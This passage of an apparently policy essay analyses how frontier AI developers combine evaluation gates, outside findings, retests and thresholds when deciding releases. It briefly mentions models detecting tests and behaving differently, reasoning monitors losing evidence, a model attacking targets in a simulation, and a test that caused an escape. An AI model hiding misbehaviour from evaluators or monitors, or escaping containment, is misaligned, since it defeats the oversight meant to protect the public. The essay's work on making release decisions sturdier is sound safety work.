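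Regulators such as bank supervisors can punish a company that doesn't act on their findings, but AI evaluators can't. The National Transportation Safety Board is a closer comparison because it investigates accidents and makes recommendations but can't enforce them. Federal law still requires the Secretary of Transportation to respond within 90 days to each recommendation the board sends to the secretary, stating whether the department will adopt it fully, partly or not at all, with reasons for any refusal. That duty applies to a government department and not to airlines, so lawmakers would have to extend the idea to cover private AI developers.

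A similar duty would suit disputed findings like GAO's. Anthropic could reject a finding on the ground that a search engine provides the same help, and readers could judge the argument. A company that had fixed a weakness would get credit for the fix. The main risk is boilerplate responses. A rule could limit these by requiring the company to name the change it made or say that it made none.

Several proposals would supply parts of such a system. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes sending the full findings, including confidential details, to the company and a body that oversees the evaluators. That body could follow up on repairs too sensitive to describe in public. The public would get a structured statement of the result and its limits. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* borrows from software security. It asks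 developers to set up channels for reporting flaws, including those that affect several companies' models, and to give legal protection to outsiders who report them.

A public authority would need enough staff to deal with the reports. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cites an estimate that handling mandatory incident reports would cost the US cybersecurity agency billions of dollars over ten years. It recommends clear criteria for what people must report, partly to reduce the work of investigating. A duty to report only significant findings should cost far less, since the Belfer Center study found only 179 of them in three and a half years. However, a legal duty might encourage evaluators to report more.

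If developers had a duty to respond to outside findings, the deadline would matter as much as the duty itself. A reply could inform a release decision only if it were due before launch. If OpenAI had been given 90 days from Astra's launch to answer UK AISI, its reply would have been due on 2 December 2026, after the company had moved on to GPT-6.2.

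## When more layers of evaluation make release decisions steadier, and when they do not

Most proposals would add something to a process that already has many steps, whether a duty to answer outside findings, a longer outside test, or an internal auditor. An extra layer can catch a hazard that the others missed, but it can also block safe models, lead other reviewers to relax, or produce a result that nobody knows how to weigh against the rest.

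One way to judge a release process is to ask whether its decisions are steady. A decision is steady if it meets three conditions:

- **The same evidence leads to the same outcome.** It should not matter which executive is on duty, or whether a report arrives on a Monday or a Friday.
- **Small errors do not flip it.** A few lucky answers should not turn a refusal into an approval.
- **The developer does not soon reverse it.** OpenAI began withdrawing its GPT-4o update four days after the release started, so that decision was not steady.

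A steady decision can still be wrong. A developer that released every model without looking at the tests would satisfy the first two conditions. Reversing a decision is sometimes right, for instance when customers discover something that no reasonable test would have shown. But if small chance events can change the outcome, even a correct decision is partly luck, and outsiders can't work out what evidence would have stopped the release.

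Nobody knows the precise error rates of real gates, so the rates in the following calculations are illustrative. The calculations show how layers combine, not how any particular company performs.

### Vetoes, majorities and second chances

*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985) compares two ways of combining the decisions of people who judge projects and sometimes get them wrong. In a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if one bureau and then a second approve it. In a polyarchy, two firms judge separately, and the project goes ahead if either accepts it.

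If each judge accepts a given project with probability p, a hierarchy accepts it with probability p² and a polyarchy with probability p(2 − p). The difference, 2p(1 − p), is the chance that the two judges disagree. A hierarchy therefore accepts fewer bad projects than a polyarchy, but also fewer good ones.

Release gates form a hierarchy if each can stop the model. Suppose that three gates miss a hazard 20%, 30% and 30% of the time, and that each wrongly objects to 10% of safe models. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss the hazard in 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 1.8% of cases, but together they block 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1% of safe models. The table compares this rule with more lenient ones.

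| Rule for release | Safe models blocked | Hazardous models released |
|---|---|---|
| All three gates must approve | 27.1% | 1.8% |
| Two of the three must approve | 2.8% | 17.4% |
| Any one may approve | 0.1% | 60.8% |

A developer that blocks more than a quarter of its safe models will soon want to overrule its gates. Leaders who are used to overruling false alarms may then overrule a valid warning. The two-of-three rule removes most false alarms, but it releases nearly ten times as many hazardous models as the three vetoes do.

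The better rule depends on how harmful each mistake is. If one model in ten is hazardous, giving each of three gates a veto is better than a two-of-three rule when releasing a hazardous model is more than about 14 times as bad as blocking a safe one. Releasing a model that helps people make a pathogen easily exceeds that ratio, but releasing one with an irritating tone, which a developer can correct within days, probably doesn't. A company could therefore give every gate a veto over catastrophic hazards and use a majority for lesser faults. *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) treats the same question as finding the best level of consensus for a committee, taking into account the cost of each further evaluation.

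Developers can also reduce false alarms by having a different team review each objection. If the second team upholds 95% of correct objections and 20% of mistaken ones, the developer would block about 5% of safe models and release about 7% of hazardous ones. This is a reasonable compromise for moderate hazards, but the review takes time and gives hazardous models another chance to be released.

The 1985 model fits AI companies imperfectly because its bureaus tell each other only whether they approve. A reviewer at an AI company can also pass on the test logs and the reasons for doubt, so a second reviewer can look harder at whatever made the first hesitate.

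Which structure does better can also change once judges adjust their standards to the structure they work in. In one of Sah and Stiglitz's examples, the polyarchy does better when fewer than half the projects are good, the reverse of their result with fixed standards. This result is a poor reason to give dangerous models several chances, because the example assumes that a bad project loses only as much as a good one gains.

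### Shared blind spots

The 1.8% figure also assumes that the gates miss hazards independently. Suppose instead that none of the three gates can detect the hazard in 10% of hazardous models, and that they miss it at the earlier rates in the other 90%. They would then let through 10% + 0.9 × 1.8% = 11.6% of hazardous models, more than six times as many as before.

Part of the increase comes from making each gate slightly worse; the first, for example, now misses 28% of hazards. But if the developer brought the gates' overall miss rates back to 20%, 30% and 30% with the shared blind spot still in place, about 10.5% of hazards would still get through. A developer that measured each gate separately would see the same rates as in the first calculation and might wrongly expect only 1.8% to get through.

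Layers of evaluation can share a blind spot if they use the same question set, the same early checkpoint or the same weak prompts. Evaluation awareness, where a model detects that it is being tested and changes its behaviour, could make several behaviour tests unreliable at once. The GPT-4o case had a similar overlap, since both the training and the user trial rewarded answers that people liked.

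Safety researchers often explain such failures with James Reason's "Swiss cheese" model. *Swiss Cheese Model*, from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), describes each slice as a barrier against a particular hazard. Before an operation, one slice might be a surgeon marking the correct side of the body with the patient's help, and another a colleague checking the records and the mark in the operating room. Investigations of major accidents tend to find several smaller failures that together allowed the harm.

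Reason also distinguished operators' mistakes from latent conditions, which are weaknesses that designers and managers create and that may go unnoticed for a long time. *James Reason's Swiss Cheese Model* notes that he thought latent conditions could be the more significant cause of accidents. OpenAI's incomplete monitoring before the Hugging Face attack fits this description. A latent condition can also weaken several layers at once. A rushed schedule, for example, may shorten the internal tests, the outside tests and the final review.

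*Hot cheese* reports that critics call the Swiss cheese model too simple and too static. The criticism is fair for AI releases, where one layer can change another. If a developer trains an AI model to stop writing about misbehaviour, it may do better on a behaviour test while a monitor that reads its reasoning loses the evidence it needs. According to EBSCO, Reason himself later questioned how much attention investigators gave to conditions far removed from an accident, since in some cases the unsafe act is the main cause.

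The model also has defenders. Hopkins (2023), in *Leveson and Dekker on Reason*, argues that two of its best-known critics misunderstood it. Larouzee and Le Coze (2020), in *Good and bad reasons*, conclude that it is still relevant because it addresses whole systems and because high-risk industries still use it. Continued use shows that people find the model helpful, but not that it predicts accidents. The model gives a developer a good reason to look for holes but no way to calculate how often they line up.

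The remedy is to add a gate that fails for different reasons than the existing ones. Suppose the developer adds a fourth gate that also misses 30% of hazards. If it has the same blind spot as the others, the share of hazardous models released falls only from 11.6% to 10.5%. If it catches 70% of hazards even inside the blind spot, the share falls to 3.5%.

Ordinary work by staff can serve as a check, as OpenAI found with its long-running model. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes Apollo's current assessment at OpenAI, which combines different kinds of evidence about a single danger. If a model recognises the tests and behaves well in them, the training records might still show that it had an incentive to deceive.

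Different methods need different experts and tools, so they cost more than repeating a familiar test, and their results are harder to compare. Even with perfectly independent checks, a developer can't eliminate error at a reasonable price. Sah (1991) discusses a theorem for building a completely reliable system from unreliable parts, but it requires infinitely many parts.

### Extra checks that weaken the others

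After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts called for more guards at American nuclear sites. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that this could make the sites less secure. He understood why leaders wanted to be seen acting after a disaster, but argued that the right response was unclear if they didn't know what had caused the problem. AI developers face a similar temptation after an incident, because announcing a new review board is easier than diagnosing what went wrong.

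Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, tested Sagan's three main arguments in a computer simulation. The first concerns common-mode errors, in which one fault disables the whole system. An aeroplane with four engines is less likely to lose all power than one with two, but more likely to have an engine fire that destroys the aircraft. Similarly, each additional guard might be working for the attackers.

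An AI evaluation can cause the accident it is supposed to prevent, as OpenAI's hacking test did in July 2026. If each such test had a 1% chance of a serious escape, the chance of at least one across ten independent tests would be 9.6%. In the simulation, security improved at first as the site hired guards, then declined before reaching the target because the capacity to supervise them had not grown. AI developers should therefore expand isolation and monitoring before adding dangerous tests. This can be expensive, as OpenAI found when it raised its security standards in August 2026.

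Sagan's second argument is that people make less effort when they think somebody else will do the job, which he calls social shirking. Suppose a single careful gate misses 20% of hazards. If the company adds a second gate and both teams relax until each misses 45%, the two gates together still miss about 20% (0.45 × 0.45).

In Sah and Stiglitz's model, bureaus in a hierarchy use a lower standard than firms in a polyarchy, partly because they know someone else will check the project. This is sensible in the model because two very strict bureaus would reject too many good projects. A lower standard becomes dangerous when the later check is weaker than the earlier reviewers assumed. For example, an internal team might leave a difficult biology question to outside testers without knowing that the testers will have only four days.

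The third argument, overcompensation, is that people take more risks when they feel better protected. In the first calculation, adding the third gate reduces the share of hazardous models released from 6% to 1.8%. If the company then felt safe enough to submit more than 3.3 times as many models, and the same share were hazardous, more hazardous models would reach the public than before.

The simulation supported two of the three arguments. Common-mode errors reduced security, and shirking wasted effort and made those errors worse. Overcompensation did not reduce security by itself, but it left the system more vulnerable to a common-mode error. Ghaffarzadegan used a simulation because real data on such attacks are scarce, so the result shows that Sagan's reasoning is coherent but does not show that these effects are large.

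The size of the shirking effect matters a great deal. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, points out that Sagan assumed a strong form of shirking, in which each new guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness. Bunn compares this with versions in which the reduction is 15% or 5% of the current level. The table shows the chance that at least one guard succeeds if the guards act independently and a lone guard succeeds 75% of the time.

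| Guards | Each new guard takes off 15 points | Each new guard takes off 15% | Each new guard takes off 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Under Sagan's assumption, a site should stop at two guards. Under the mildest assumption, each additional guard still helps, but less than the one before. Bunn adds that a larger group can make its members more effective. Guards who might run away if they expected to lose may fight if they have enough support. Similarly, a reviewer who might give in when objecting to a launch alone may hold out if a second reviewer shares the same worry.

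Others replied to Sagan too. Ghaffarzadegan reports that Yellman thought Sagan had exaggerated the dangers of redundancy, and that Carroll thought its most important effect was to make people feel safe. Apostolakis doubted that extra guards count as redundancy, because one guard can't necessarily do the whole job.

Apostolakis's objection helps when counting AI evaluations. A biology test does not back up a hacking test, so a model can go through ten layers and face only one check for a given hazard. OpenAI's four outside assessors mostly examine different questions, according to ITPro. This widens coverage, but many of those questions will get only one outside assessment. A developer should therefore count the checks for each hazard separately.

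Bunn recommends measuring guards' performance in mock attacks, and a developer could test its gates in a similar way. It could submit a checkpoint with a known hazard, or a report with a planted error, for review and record which gates detected the problem. As Bunn suggests for guards, people outside the team under test should design the exercise. The exercise would take up reviewers' time, and they might recognise it and try harder than usual.

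An audit of the process may cost less. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) compares audits of models, of the systems around them and of governance. Model audits are expensive, delay releases most and go out of date fastest. Governance audits, which examine who may decide, escalate or override, are cheaper, stay valid for longer and interfere less with releases. They can reveal that two teams each thought the other was checking a hazard, but they can't find the hazard itself.

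### Repeating a test until the model passes

Retesting can undo the strictness of a veto. If a developer reruns a test and accepts any pass, it in effect turns its gate into a polyarchy, where one approval is enough. Suppose a test catches a hazardous model 80% of the time. If the developer runs it three times without changing the model, the model has a 1 − 0.8³ = 48.8% chance of passing at least once. With ten attempts, the chance is 89%.

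This can happen without dishonesty. A team may believe a software fault caused a bad result and rerun the test until the result looks normal. It may also test several nearly identical checkpoints and choose the one that passes. The calculation assumes that the results are independent, so the danger is smaller if the test gives the same result every time.

The remedy is to decide on the number of runs beforehand and count them all. If the model must pass at least two of three, the hazardous model gets through 10.4% of the time, compared with 20% for a single test. A safe model that passes each run 90% of the time gets through 97.2% of the time, so this rule reduces both kinds of mistake. The rule also triples the testing, which is practical for an automated quiz but much less so for a human uplift study that takes weeks.

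If the developer has changed the model to fix a problem, it should test again. But engineers who know the questions may have fixed only the cases in the first test, so the second round needs new questions, which take experts time to write. It also needs a record of every failed attempt, so that reviewers can see how many tries it took to pass.

### Scores close to a threshold

When an AI model's true score is near a fixed threshold, a small measurement error can decide the outcome. In Sah and Stiglitz's 1985 model, a judge sees a project's value with a random error and accepts the project if the observed value is above a set level. *The Efficiency of Mediocrity* (Kretschmer and Jaspersen, 2020) uses the same rule and assumes that the error is normally distributed. If R is the threshold and x is the true score, the chance that the measured score exceeds R is 1 − F(R − x), where F is the cumulative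 distribution function of the error.

A model whose true score is 2 points below the threshold, on a test with a standard error of 5 points, has about a 34% chance of scoring above the threshold and a 66% chance of scoring below it. Two tests of the same model would therefore lead to different decisions in about 45% of cases (2 × 0.34 × 0.66), close to the 50% expected if each decision were made by tossing a coin.

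Adding questions reduces the disagreement slowly. Four times as many questions would halve the standard error and reduce the disagreement to about 33%. Reducing it to 10% would take 16 times the original number. Adding questions does not correct errors that affect every run, such as those caused by poor elicitation.

A developer can instead add a margin by applying the safeguards 10 points below the original threshold. The model in this example is then 8 points above the new threshold, and two tests of it disagree only about 10% of the time. However, a weaker model 12 points below the original threshold is only 2 points below the new one, so two tests of that model disagree 45% of the time. The margin shifts the frequent disagreements to weaker models, for which a mistake is less dangerous.

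This is usually a good trade-off, but more customers will face safeguards they don't need. A model 5 points below the danger level would get the stricter safeguards about 84% of the time. A developer can reduce this problem by testing models with borderline scores more fully. The borderline zone would still have a cutoff, but crossing it by chance would add some weeks of work and would not by itself release a dangerous model.

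### Findings that arrive after the launch date is set

The same finding can lead to different decisions depending on when it arrives. If a report that a model ignores its limits arrives three weeks before launch, the company might train the model further. If it arrives two days before launch, when the company has already promised the product to customers, leaders may add a warning to the system card and release the model anyway. The evidence is the same in both cases, so the decision fails the first condition for steadiness.

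A short window also means that evaluators find less before launch. If a serious fault were equally likely to be found on any of 20 working days of testing, evaluators with five days would find it before launch a quarter of the time. More evaluators with the same five days would help only if they found faults faster or tested different things. The comparison in which UK AISI found Astra worse than its predecessors became public 25 days after launch.

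The remedy is to let the release date depend on the evidence. A developer could announce a launch only after the outside reports are in, or promise in advance to postpone it if a finding exceeds a certain severity. OpenAI accepted a delay during development when it paused training in August 2026. Delaying a public launch would be harder because customers and investors would notice.

According to IT之家, OpenAI accepts that safety cases slow its releases but says they give it more confidence to proceed.

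An open-ended right to postpone would also let one weak report delay a safe model repeatedly. A developer can limit this by deciding beforehand how severe a finding must be to justify a delay, and by allowing a fixed extension to investigate. It could also release the model to a small group of closely supervised customers on the planned date, and delay general release until the remaining reports arrive. This would reduce the commercial loss, but those first customers would still take some risk.

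### Results that conflict

More evaluators produce more disagreement, which makes release decisions unsteady if nobody has decided how to settle it. OpenAI's honeypot test and UK AISI's simulated exercise gave very different impressions of how well Astra stayed within limits. Two executives could have read both results and reached opposite, defensible conclusions.

A company can specify who makes the final decision. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, lets leadership accept or reject its advisers' recommendations. This prevents a stalemate, but the outcome may still depend on who the leaders are and what they find convincing.

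A steadier process also needs a rule for weighing conflicting results. For dangerous capabilities, one confirmed success should normally outweigh several failures, because evaluators may fail to elicit a capability the model has. For behaviour, developers could rely on the worst credible result until someone explains it. For example, if OpenAI thought that Astra attacked targets only because it correctly recognised a simulation, OpenAI would have to test that explanation before discounting the result.

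Such a rule produces more false alarms as the number of evaluators grows. If five independent evaluators each wrongly flag 10% of safe models, 41% of safe models would get at least one false alarm. This gives developers a reason to invite fewer evaluators, or only lenient ones. To avoid this, a developer should commit to its list of evaluators before testing starts, allow time to rerun disputed tests, and publish its reasons when it overrides a bad result. The extra work is worthwhile because otherwise the developer's leaders can choose whichever result supports the launch.

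### Thresholds that change when a model reaches them

A threshold can't make release decisions steadier if the company rewrites it whenever a model gets close. OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework as its models neared the Critical level for cybersecurity, and Anthropic has reworded its CB-2 threshold, though it calls the change a clarification. Clauses that let a company relax its safeguards when a competitor does can also make decisions less steady.

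Some threshold revisions are improvements. A company writes its thresholds before it has seen a model with the ability they describe, and the first such model may show that a threshold was vague or measured the wrong thing. But by then, the people revising it know which wording would delay their product. Even an honest improvement will look suspicious because outsiders can't easily tell it from a convenient change.

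A developer could judge each model by the release rules that applied when its training began, with stricter changes taking effect immediately and more lenient ones applying only to later models. If it needed to depart from the old rules, it could publish the model's results under both versions and have its board or an outside body approve the change. The main drawback is that the developer may have to hold back a model under a rule it now believes is mistaken.

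On 1 December 2026, InfoCom reported that Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had proposed common safety standards to limit how far superintelligent systems may exceed human abilities. The limits could change as confidence in safety techniques grows and as human abilities develop. Each time a company's models were about to pass a limit, the company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate. The proposal leaves open who would enforce this.

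OpenAI suggests basing the limits on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text, together with other evaluations. Perplexity can be averaged over a lot of text, so its random error should be small and fewer models would cross the limit by chance. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that the figures are hard to compare between companies and do not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. Those gains could make a model much more capable without bringing it near the limit. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's published figures, which come from its internal code.

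An adjustable limit could still support steady decisions if the standards stated in advance what evidence would justify raising it. OpenAI proposes that the criteria for passing the first limit focus on whether people can monitor the models. A standard could, for example, require outside evaluators to hide sabotage in a model's work and check that monitors catch a fixed share of it. Companies would need to agree on that share before seeing their next models' results, because otherwise the limit would be no firmer than the thresholds they rewrite today.
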